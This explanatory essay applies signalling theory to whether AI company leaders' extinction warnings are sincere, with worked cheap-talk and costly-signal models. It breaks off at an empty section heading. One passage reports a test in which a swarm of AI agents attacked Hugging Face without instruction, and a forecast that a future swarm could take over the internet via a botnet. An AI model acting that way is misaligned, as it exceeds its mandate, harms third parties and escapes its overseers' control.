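# Are AI companies' catastrophe warnings costly signals or cheap talk?

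## What the companies have said and what makes a warning believable

A catastrophe warning is a public statement by an AI company or its leaders that advanced AI could cause human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. The heads of three leading developers have made or signed such statements: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three companies continue to train more capable models. Since at least 2023, commentators have disagreed about what the warnings reveal, especially about whether the people who issue them believe them.

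Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies when an audience can believe a message whose sender may have reasons to mislead. It helps outsiders judge how much a company's words and actions reveal about its beliefs, but it cannot settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### The warnings from 2015 to 2026

The oldest line that critics still quote predates OpenAI. In early June 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, was interviewed on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference. He said AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that some great companies would appear before then. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, printed the line that day, just above Altman's remark that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will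 probably lead to the end of the world* records a looser wording, with "sort of" in it, that circulates online. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the remark at least partly a joke, and it is hard to hear it otherwise, since Altman gave no figure or date. But he took the subject seriously. He had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research, and that same year he wrote a two-part blog post, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, whose first part explains why people should fear machine intelligence.

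By 2023 Altman was running OpenAI and spoke more plainly. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes him describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us" on the StrictlyVC podcast and telling a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong".

The best-known collective warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that nobody from Meta's leadership did. The statement gives no probability or date,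 so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

Amodei's often-repeated 25% comes from the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025, where an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and then, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That is vaguer than the destruction of humanity, so it is a mistake to quote the figure as a 25% chance of extinction. Axios also reports no time span for it. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well.

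In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development.

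On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In the thread, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express the same fear in private. He left before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His thread is a former employee's testimony about what others believe, so it is a different kind of evidence from a company's own warning. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, credits Coxon with an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The thread as quoted in Hindustan Times contains no percentage,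 and the figure closely resembles one that a colleague gave.

That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he replied, and he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this is Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic has assigned no such probability.

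Amodei did not disown either man. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, with the same disregard for its instructions, could take over the internet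 with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having third parties confirm it, not halting training. He had not asked for this earlier because he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce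 the danger. His signing of the extinction statement in 2023 was consistent with this view, but it was not a call to slow down.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies, which came within two days. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* both list Hassabis among those who agreed, but neither quotes him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors, along with mechanisms "to make this more than just talk".

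These statements are hard to compare because they differ in outcome, time frame and precision. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's figure alongside estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely (a 10% to 20% chance of extinction), Musk (as high as 20%) and Amodei (25%), though it calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Hubinger was talking about every human dying within ten years, while Amodei's 25% was for a bad outcome with no date. Amodei's forecast of September 2026 concerns a botnet within a year. Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

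### What a warranty reveals and a slogan does not

Nadella's "more than just talk" is close to a distinction that signalling theorists draw. For example, a shopper must choose between two washing machines that look alike, but one maker's machines rarely break and the other's break more often. Each maker knows how reliable its machines are, but the shopper cannot tell. Theorists would call the maker the sender, and this hidden fact about it its *type*. A *signal* is an observable statement or act from which others infer something that the sender privately knows or believes.

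Both makers can print "built to last" on the box. The slogan costs nothing and commits neither of them to anything, and shoppers can't check it in the shop. This is *cheap talk*. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough. For example, a shop assistant who earns the same commission on either machine has no reason to mislead the shopper, so the shopper can learn from her which model keeps coming back for repair. The makers' slogans are not informative in this way, because each maker wants the sale whatever the quality of its machine.

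Now suppose the makers can offer free repairs for five years. In this invented example, a repair costs $300, 2% of the reliable machines and 30% of the unreliable ones need one within the five years, and shoppers will pay $40 more for a machine with a warranty. On average, the warranty costs the reliable maker $6 a machine and the unreliable maker $90. The reliable maker gains $34 on each sale by offering it, while the unreliable maker would lose $50. Only the reliable maker offers the warranty, so a shopper who sees one can infer which maker the machine came from. The warranty is a *costly signal* because a sender of the other type would lose by sending it. Expense alone is not enough, because if the warranty cost each maker $6, both would offer it and shoppers would learn nothing from it.

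Outsiders want to know whether a company that warns of catastrophe believes the risk is high. They see interviews, signatures and essays, and have to decide whether these are costly signals or cheap talk. That depends on how much a warning harms or benefits a company that believes the risk is high, compared with one that doesn't.

The comparison with washing machines fails in two ways. First, an owner can collect on a warranty if the machine fails, but nobody can collect on a catastrophe warning. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate of a little above 10%, which leaves nearly a 90% chance of survival. If humanity is gone, nobody will be left to give him credit. Second, manufacturers advertise their machines' virtues, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction seems to confess a fault, and listeners usually trust a confession more than a boast. In this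 case the two are hard to separate, because a system that could overpower humanity could presumably also do a great deal of paid work.

### Sincere, right, or useful to the company

Much of the public debate treats three questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether he is right, and whether the statement serves his company. The first depends on what he believes, the second on how the technology develops, and the third on how customers, investors and governments react. Answering one does not settle the others. A burglar-alarm salesman who worries about burglaries on his own street is sincere when he says so, even though he profits from it. A colleague who doesn't care about burglaries may give the same talk in a district that has many, and it will be true.

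Alex Kantrowitz, in the newsletter Big Technology, is one of the few commentators to consider the warnings' accuracy, sincerity and self-interest separately. He dismisses the lab employees' percentages as guesswork about what may happen after years of further development, and says that attaching a number only makes them look mathematical. He has no doubt that many in Silicon Valley sincerely hold the fear. He thinks that warnings are bad marketing for the companies, because they invite pauses and could hurt plans to sell shares to the public, but good marketing for whistleblowers, who can look forward to podcasts, book deals and jobs in advocacy. He adds that these rewards do not invalidate what the whistleblowers say.

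A warning's sincerity proves little about the danger, but it still matters, mainly because insiders may know something that outsiders don't. People at these companies work with models and test results that outsiders have not seen, so an honest report of their alarm carries information that a bystander's would not. How much information it carries is uncertain. Veiga reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which more than 100 independent experts advised, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous". According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A listener can therefore accept that Hubinger means his figure and still treat it as a rough expression of worry.

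The size of the audience doesn't help answer any of the three questions. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mostly to timing and a public already hostile to data centres. He also cites the "availability cascade" of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, which can spread true and false warnings equally readily because a claim comes to seem plausible when people keep hearing it.

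It is also not always clear whose sincerity is in question. "The company believes" is shorthand for what its decision-makers believe, which can differ between firms and within one. Coxon, for example, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, whereas those at Anthropic understood them well and were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

### Three readings of the warnings

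Some commentators think the warnings are sincere. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke argues that many AI researchers do believe this, and points out that people in the field have been thinking and writing about it since the mid-2000s. He was responding to sceptical readers, some of whom suspected a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or an attempt to lift share prices. Others thought that anyone who really believed it would be bombing data centres instead of posting on social media. The history is decent evidence that the belief was not invented for the current market. It is weaker evidence that any particular executive holds the belief, since an executive may have picked up the field's vocabulary without the conviction.

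Others see the warnings as marketing. On the day of the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei had to respond to the cynical view that the warnings are all marketing. Axios reports that in September 2026, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A variant of this view is that the companies exaggerate the danger to get governments to adopt rules that keep rivals out. China's state-run Global Times made this argument about Amodei's essay, calling it an attempt to preserve American dominance, in part through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei acknowledges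 in the essay that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

A third group thinks that the belief is sincere and also suits the business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he is asking to slow a race he is currently winning, with a share offering in preparation and talk of a $30 trillion market. Quartz read the January 2026 essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. Anthropic is fairly open about the overlap. Amodei describes the company's strategy as showing that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, and he recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Calculation can also come from outside the company. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism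 Media-Hacking Playbook*, finds Coxon's fear sincere but attributes his publicity to an organised network that Coxon had joined before he worked at a laboratory.

If this last reading is right and a warning benefits the company that issues it, then a company with no fear of catastrophe has reason to issue the same warning as one that sincerely believes it, and the audience cannot tell the two apart.

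## How costs, gains and beliefs decide what a warning reveals

A company with no fear of catastrophe would issue the same warning as a frightened one only if the warning left it better off. To show when that happens, the model below sets out what a warning costs each of two types of company, what it earns them and how much they care about the danger. The numbers are made up and can be read as millions of dollars.

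### Two companies and one decision

One company, the believer, thinks that the risk of catastrophe is high. The other, the non-believer, thinks it is negligible. Issuing a warning costs either company an amount C, for example because customers leave or lawmakers impose rules it dislikes. The warning also earns either company an amount B, for example because investors take the danger as proof of a powerful product. The *net cost* of the warning is the difference:

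N = C − B

When N is negative, the warning pays for itself.

The believer has a further reason to speak. It thinks that a warning may prompt governments or rivals to act and so make a catastrophe less likely, and it values that reduction in danger at V. The non-believer sees hardly any danger to reduce, so its V is close to zero. Each company warns if V is at least as large as N. It follows that only the believer warns when

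V(non-believer) < N ≤ V(believer)

Suppose V is 10 for the believer and 0 for the non-believer. Three combinations of cost and gain then lead to three different outcomes.

| Cost C | Gain B | Net cost N | Believer's result, V − N | Non-believer's result, V − N | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | +5 | −5 | Only the believer |
| 8 | 9 | −1 | +11 | +1 | Both |
| 15 | 3 | 12 | −2 | −12 | Neither |

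With C = 8 and B = 3 the outcome is *separating*, meaning that only believers warn, so anyone who hears a warning knows it came from a believer. With C = 8 and B = 9 the outcome is *pooling*, meaning that both types warn and the audience learns nothing. The cost is 8 in both cases, so a large cost doesn't show that a warning is sincere if the gain is larger. Someone who defends a company's sincerity by listing the business it has lost is leaving out what it gained by warning. When C rises to 15, even the believer keeps quiet, and the audience can't tell the two types apart.

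Under pooling, a warning gives the audience no reason to change its mind in either direction, but the company that issues it may still be sincere. The believer that faces C = 8 and B = 9 means what it says and comes out 11 ahead.

As with the washing-machine warranty, what a signal reveals depends on its cost to a sender of the other type. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), which is about relations between countries, treats a signal as more credible the greater its net cost to a dishonest sender. In the model, that net cost is N.

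V depends on both how bad the company thinks a catastrophe would be and how much it thinks a warning would lower the risk. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. A company that is sure of disaster but also sure that nobody will listen has a V near zero and behaves like a company that doesn't believe in the risk. The same is true of a company that thinks others have already made the point.

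B can also change once the audience starts drawing conclusions. Suppose only believers warn at first, and people come to see the companies that warn as conscientious. Those companies may then attract better recruits and friendlier officials, which could raise B from 3 to 9. At 9, the non-believer warns too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers and raises this problem for anyone who relies on such signals, since the link between a signal and its meaning can weaken when senders know what they gain from it.

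### How far a warning should move an outsider

In practice, outsiders don't know C or B, and both vary from company to company. So they can rarely conclude from a warning that the company believes it, but they can still adjust the odds that it does.

Suppose the net cost of a warning is zero or less for 60% of companies, between 0 and 10 for another 30%, and above 10 for the remaining 10%, whatever they believe. Non-believers warn only when the net cost is zero or less, so 60% of them warn. Believers warn whenever it is 10 or less, so 90% of them do. An outsider who starts out thinking it equally likely that a company is a believer or a non-believer can apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

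P(believer | warning) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Among 100 believers and 100 non-believers, 90 believers and 60 non-believers would warn, so 90 of the 150 who warn, or 60%, are believers. The warning therefore raises the outsider's estimate that the warner is a believer from 50% to 60%, a small increase.

Now suppose that warnings bring a net gain at only 10% of companies and have a net cost between 0 and 10 at 80%. Believers still warn 90% of the time, but non-believers warn only 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 90 out of 100, or 90%. Believers behave identically in the two examples, so the difference comes entirely from how often non-believers warn. Testimony that a particular executive sounds sincere therefore has limited value unless an outsider also knows how often an executive without the belief would sound the same.

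Silence can shift the odds more than a warning when few companies stay silent. If 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers warn, 10 believers and 40 non-believers out of the 200 stay silent, so an outsider should lower the probability that a silent company is a believer from 50% to 20%.

The conclusion someone should draw from a warning also depends on what they believed before. A sceptic who begins with a 10% probability that the company is a believer should move only to about 14% if believers warn 90% of the time and non-believers 60%, and to 50% if non-believers warn only 10% of the time. Two people can therefore hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree. This probably explains some of the dispute over whether the warnings are marketing. Goedecke points out that people in the field were writing about extinction in the mid-2000s. A reader who knows this starts with a higher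 probability than one who has mainly watched technology companies sell things.

Warnings from companies that deal with the same investors, reporters and lawmakers are not independent, so each additional warning adds less evidence than it would if they were. If believers warn 90% of the time and non-believers 60%, three independent warnings would raise an outsider's estimate from 50% to about 77%. But if a single incentive would lead every non-believer in the industry to warn, the second and third warnings add almost nothing to the first.

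### Where the theory comes from

Michael Spence worked out the logic of separation in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see which applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones half that. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of schooling and 1 to everybody else. If the required level is more than 1, the less productive applicants would have to spend more than the 1 they stand to gain, so they don't go to school. If it is less than 2, the more productive ones can reach it for less than 1, so they do. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though Spence assumed that schooling does nothing for productivity, as Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

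Spence's applicants differ in how costly the signal is to them, while the two AI companies differ in how much they value a safer world. Either difference can let a signal reveal the sender's type, but if the difference disappears, the signal no longer does so. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, study a recent case. Employers used to treat a written application as a costly signal of quality, and language models have made applications much easier to write.

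#### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a listener can learn when sending a message costs the speaker nothing. Their answer, as Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti summarise it in *The Confidence Game* (2026), is that talk conveys less information the further the speaker's aims diverge from the listener's, until it conveys none.

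In an AI version of their standard example, a company knows how risky its next model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk. The company wants rules 10 points stricter than that, perhaps because they would hurt its rivals more. Exact reports can't work, because if the regulator believed them, the company would add 10 to every number. Two vague messages can work, with "low" meaning a risk below 30 and "high" a risk above it. The regulator responds by setting its rules at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A company whose risk is exactly 30 would like rules at 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies with less risk do better with "low" and companies with more do better with "high", so both messages are honest.

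If the company wanted rules only 1 point stricter than the regulator does, it could send as many as seven distinct informative messages. With a gap of 25 points or more, no message would be informative. One would therefore expect vague language about risk from a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's, even if the speaker is not trying to be evasive.

If the company instead wants rules 10 points looser than the risk warrants, the dividing line moves from 30 to 70. A report of "high" then means that the risk is above 70, whereas from a company that wants stricter rules it means only that the risk is above 30. A regulator should therefore treat a warning as stronger evidence of high risk when the company dislikes the regulation that the warning invites.

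Later theorists relaxed the assumption that words are entirely free. In Navin Kartik's 2009 work, which Arghal and colleagues cite, lying has a cost for the speaker. Such a cost can restore separation in the model of the two companies. With C = 8 and B = 9, the non-believer gained 1 by warning. If lying reduces its payoff by 2, through a bad conscience or legal exposure, warning leaves it 1 worse off and it stays silent. The believer isn't lying, so it still warns. But this works only if the non-believer would have to lie to give the warning, and it can say vaguely that a catastrophe "could" happen without lying.

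A speaker who expects to be heard again may also talk more honestly to build credibility, according to a 1985 result by Sobel that Arghal and colleagues describe. This works only if listeners eventually learn whether earlier statements were right. They would have no chance to do so with extinction warnings, and a better one with Amodei's forecast of a possible botnet attack within 6 to 12 months. But he made that forecast conditional on how capable the systems become, which leaves some room to dispute afterwards whether he was right.

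#### Two audiences at once

AI companies' warnings rarely reach only one audience, since customers and investors also read what executives tell legislators. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make a statement more or less credible.

Suppose a regulator will pass a rule worth 4 to any company in the market if it believes a company's warning, and customers will take business worth 6 away from that company if they believe it. A company that believes its own warning values the rule at 3 more, because the rule would avert the danger.

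- If the company speaks only to the regulator, the believer gains 7 and the non-believer gains 4. Both warn, so the regulator learns nothing.
- If the company speaks only to customers, both types would lose 6. Neither warns, so customers learn nothing.
- If the company speaks in public, the believer gains 1 and the non-believer loses 2. Only the believer warns, and both audiences learn the truth.

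Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience keeps the speaker honest with the other. In their terms it is still cheap talk, since the speaker gains or loses only through how listeners react. In the model of the two companies, those reactions are C and B.

A second audience can also make a company less candid. A company might tell a government tester frankly about a flaw that both want fixed, yet describe it only in bland terms at a press conference that its competitors are watching. Audiences can also interpret the same statement differently. Rosenstock asks how this happens with public signals, and lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the receivers. A legislator may read a warning of extinction as a plea for rules, while an investor may read it as a claim about how powerful the product is.

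#### Evidence that a company can show or withhold

Everything so far concerns claims the audience can't check. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider a seller who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, scored from 1 to 4, where 4 is best and each score is equally common. Each developer can publish its score or say nothing. If the public assumes that a silent developer is average, at 2.5, those with a 3 or a 4 do better by publishing. The silent ones now average 1.5, so those with a 2 publish too. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that any silent developer scored a 1.

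Nobody can inspect a chief executive's belief, so it is not evidence of this kind. But people can inspect some of the traces it leaves, such as internal risk estimates, test results, minutes of meetings and the amount a company spends on safety. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could check some of these traces. If several companies let evaluators in and one refused, the refusal would be informative. The absence of Meta's leaders from the 2023 extinction statement was less informative, because nobody could have verified their beliefs even if they had signed.

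The inference from silence holds only if the audience knows that the company has the evidence, publishing it would have little downside for the company, and there is no innocent reason for withholding it. AI companies often have such a reason. For example, the details of a test that shows how a model helps with cyberattacks may be useful to attackers.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists took up these ideas to explain how a government can convince an adversary that it will fight. Threatening war costs nothing, and a government that would never fight has good reason to do it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make such a threat credible. A government can sink costs, by spending money that it won't get back whatever happens. Or it can tie its hands, by making it more damaging to back down later, for instance by publicly promising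 its own voters that it will stand firm.

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in two respects: when the sender bears the cost, and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. This gives four possible combinations. Theorists had named only two, and Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the following table come from *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

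| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the bill | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | When sending the signal | No | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Installment | Later, at once or over time | No | Keeping up systems that verify what a model does or account for the chips in a data centre |
| Reducible | When sending the signal | Yes: the sender recovers some of it by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
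| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it backs down | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |

Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. Packing is a nuisance, but someone who really leaves would have had to do it anyway. Similarly, a company that intends to release only models it understands will eventually need interpretability research, so paying for it early costs that company little in the end. A company that intends to release its models whether or not it understands them recovers much less of that expense.

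The sender may stop paying installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. For example, a company can announce ten years of outside audits and cancel them in the second year. Quek points out that an installment signal like this may need a tied-hands commitment to support it.

The strength of a tied-hands signal depends on the penalty for backing down multiplied by the chance that it is enforced. If a company would lose 20 for breaking a promise, but there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will notice and enforce the penalty, its expected loss from breaking the promise is 2. A company that doesn't believe its own warning but gains 3 from making the promise will make it and break it later.

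Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. A company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue. The revenue it has already lost is a sunk cost, and the revenue it will lose while it continues to withhold the model is an installment cost. If it has also told the public that it will wait, it has tied its hands a little.

To test how audiences respond, Quek also recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 and gave them a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a level of 2 made the threat no more credible than a level of 0, but a level of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at 2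 as well.

These results are about what people find convincing, which may differ from what is informative, and imaginary countries are very different from AI companies. Still, they suggest that the public will discount small sacrifices. An earlier experiment by Quek, from 2016, suggests that people may not respond even to an informative signal. Participants acting as senders were more likely to sink costs when Quek had assigned them a strong will to fight, so the signal carried information. But receivers gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

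A catastrophe warning on its own doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. Fearon and Quek analyse threats and promises, where the question is whether the sender will follow through. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone hasn't committed to doing anything. Any cost to the speaker comes from how people react, unless the speaker attaches a promise, as Amodei did when he offered to let evaluators in.

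### Decoding Intentions and the dispute at OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote mainly about governments. They wanted to help policymakers judge one another's intentions in AI and avoid unintended escalation. They define costly signals as statements or actions that would cause the sender political, reputational or financial loss if it backed down. Strictly, that describes tied hands, because the sender bears a sunk cost whether it backs down or not, but their report uses all four of Quek's mechanisms.

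One of its three case studies compares two companies' attempts to show a commitment to safety. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document about the model's risks and the company's tests, alongside the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude. The authors thought the delay worked better as a signal. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts, they criticised the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" on safety it may have set off, and they praised Anthropic for its restraint. By waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, they argued, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". They classed the revenue it might lose as an installment cost.

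The comparison is sensible up to a point. A system card takes some staff time and can improve a company's image, so a company with little interest in safety might well publish one. Giving up months of sales is more expensive. But the delay distinguishes Anthropic from a company without its worries only if that company would have released Claude at once. If the chatbot wasn't ready to sell, or if a reputation for caution was worth more to Anthropic than the early revenue, the net cost was small or even negative. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that some of the corporate examples had gone well, that others were uncertain, and that "the jury is still out".

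The report would probably have had few readers outside Washington if Toner had not also sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing an email seen by the New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote. According to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions, and Altman tried that October to have her removed from the board.

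Altman's complaint makes sense under the theory. People expect directors to speak well of their own company, and a director who faults it and praises a competitor can expect trouble. Readers are therefore right to give Toner's criticism more weight than the same words from a rival. But her criticism reveals her opinion of OpenAI's conduct, and little about what Altman believed about the danger.

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after employees revolted. How much the paper contributed is disputed. Toner said in May 2024 that the press had exaggerated its role. She said the problem was that, after it came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. That month she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, argued in the Economist that no AI company could be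 trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) notes. Both women later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reports. McCauley told the court that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She also said that he had failed to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

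Altman's dismissal matters more for the study of signals than the dispute over the paper. Murdick recalled that Altman had often reassured governments by pointing out that OpenAI's board could fire him, and Murdick counted this as a costly signal. It looked like a strong example of tied hands, because a chief executive who strayed from the mission would lose his job. But when the board fired Altman, it could not keep him out. If McCauley's testimony is right, the board also lacked the information it needed to tell whether he had strayed. Nobody can infer Altman's beliefs about risk from these events. But the penalty that had reassured outsiders was much less likely than it looked, and someone who did not believe in the risk could also have made a commitment with so little chance of being punished for breaking it.

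### Where the model is too simple

The model treats a company as a single sender with one set of beliefs, costs and gains. Rosenstock asks whether the relevant sender is an organisation or an individual developer, and the answer affects the calculation. An executive who gives a frightening interview may gain fame while shareholders bear the lost sales, in which case N is negative for him and positive for the company. An employee who resigns with a warning bears the financial loss herself and has no product to sell. The assumption of a single sender can fail badly, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, when a director published criticism of the company and its chief executive tried to limit the damage. It would be hard to say which of them was expressing what "OpenAI" believed.

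Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose each percentage point of risk that a company perceives adds 1 to V, so a company that sees a 10% risk has a V of 10. If the net cost of warning is 5, every company that puts the risk at 5% or more will warn. The audience learns that the warner sees a risk of at least 5%, but it can't tell a company at 6% from one at 60%. To distinguish them, it would need a signal with a net cost between 6 and 60, which only the company at 60% would send.

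Some warnings carry costs that the sender did not foresee. *Decoding Intentions* notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. The cost a company *expects* when it decides to speak is what separates believers from non-believers. Suppose a non-believer issues a warning because it expects a cost of 8 and a gain of 9. The cost is 8 as expected, but the gain is only 3. An outsider who looks at the actual figures will find a net cost of 5 and wrongly conclude that only a believer would have accepted it. For the same reason, a backlash that nobody predicted is poor evidence that a company was sincere.

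The pattern can emerge without anyone doing these calculations. Rosenstock warns against treating every signal as a deliberate strategy, partly because questioning a signal's meaning then becomes an accusation of bad faith. Companies whose leaders talk in a certain way may attract more money and talent, grow faster and be imitated, even if none of those leaders chose their words for that purpose.

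Finally, besides issuing warnings, AI companies try to persuade the public that they can be trusted with the technology. This is closer to what Yoder calls reassurance, in which one state tries to convince another that their aims are compatible. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than convincing an opponent of one's resolve to fight, and two of the reasons apply reasonably well to AI companies. First, reassuring gestures tend to harm even honest senders. A state that disarms becomes more vulnerable, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. Honest senders therefore hesitate, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass for them. Second, observers often can't tell which of a sender's goals explains its behaviour. For example, Amodei has called for slowing a race that, as Karpf observed, he is winning.

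## Whether warnings bring regulation the companies do not want

People who think the warnings are sincere often argue that a company invites regulation when it tells legislators its product could kill everyone, and that most businesses would rather avoid regulation. In the model, that would make regulation part of C, the cost of warning. But a company may want to be regulated, either because it fears the technology or because it expects regulation to hurt its rivals more.

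### Three companies and two rules

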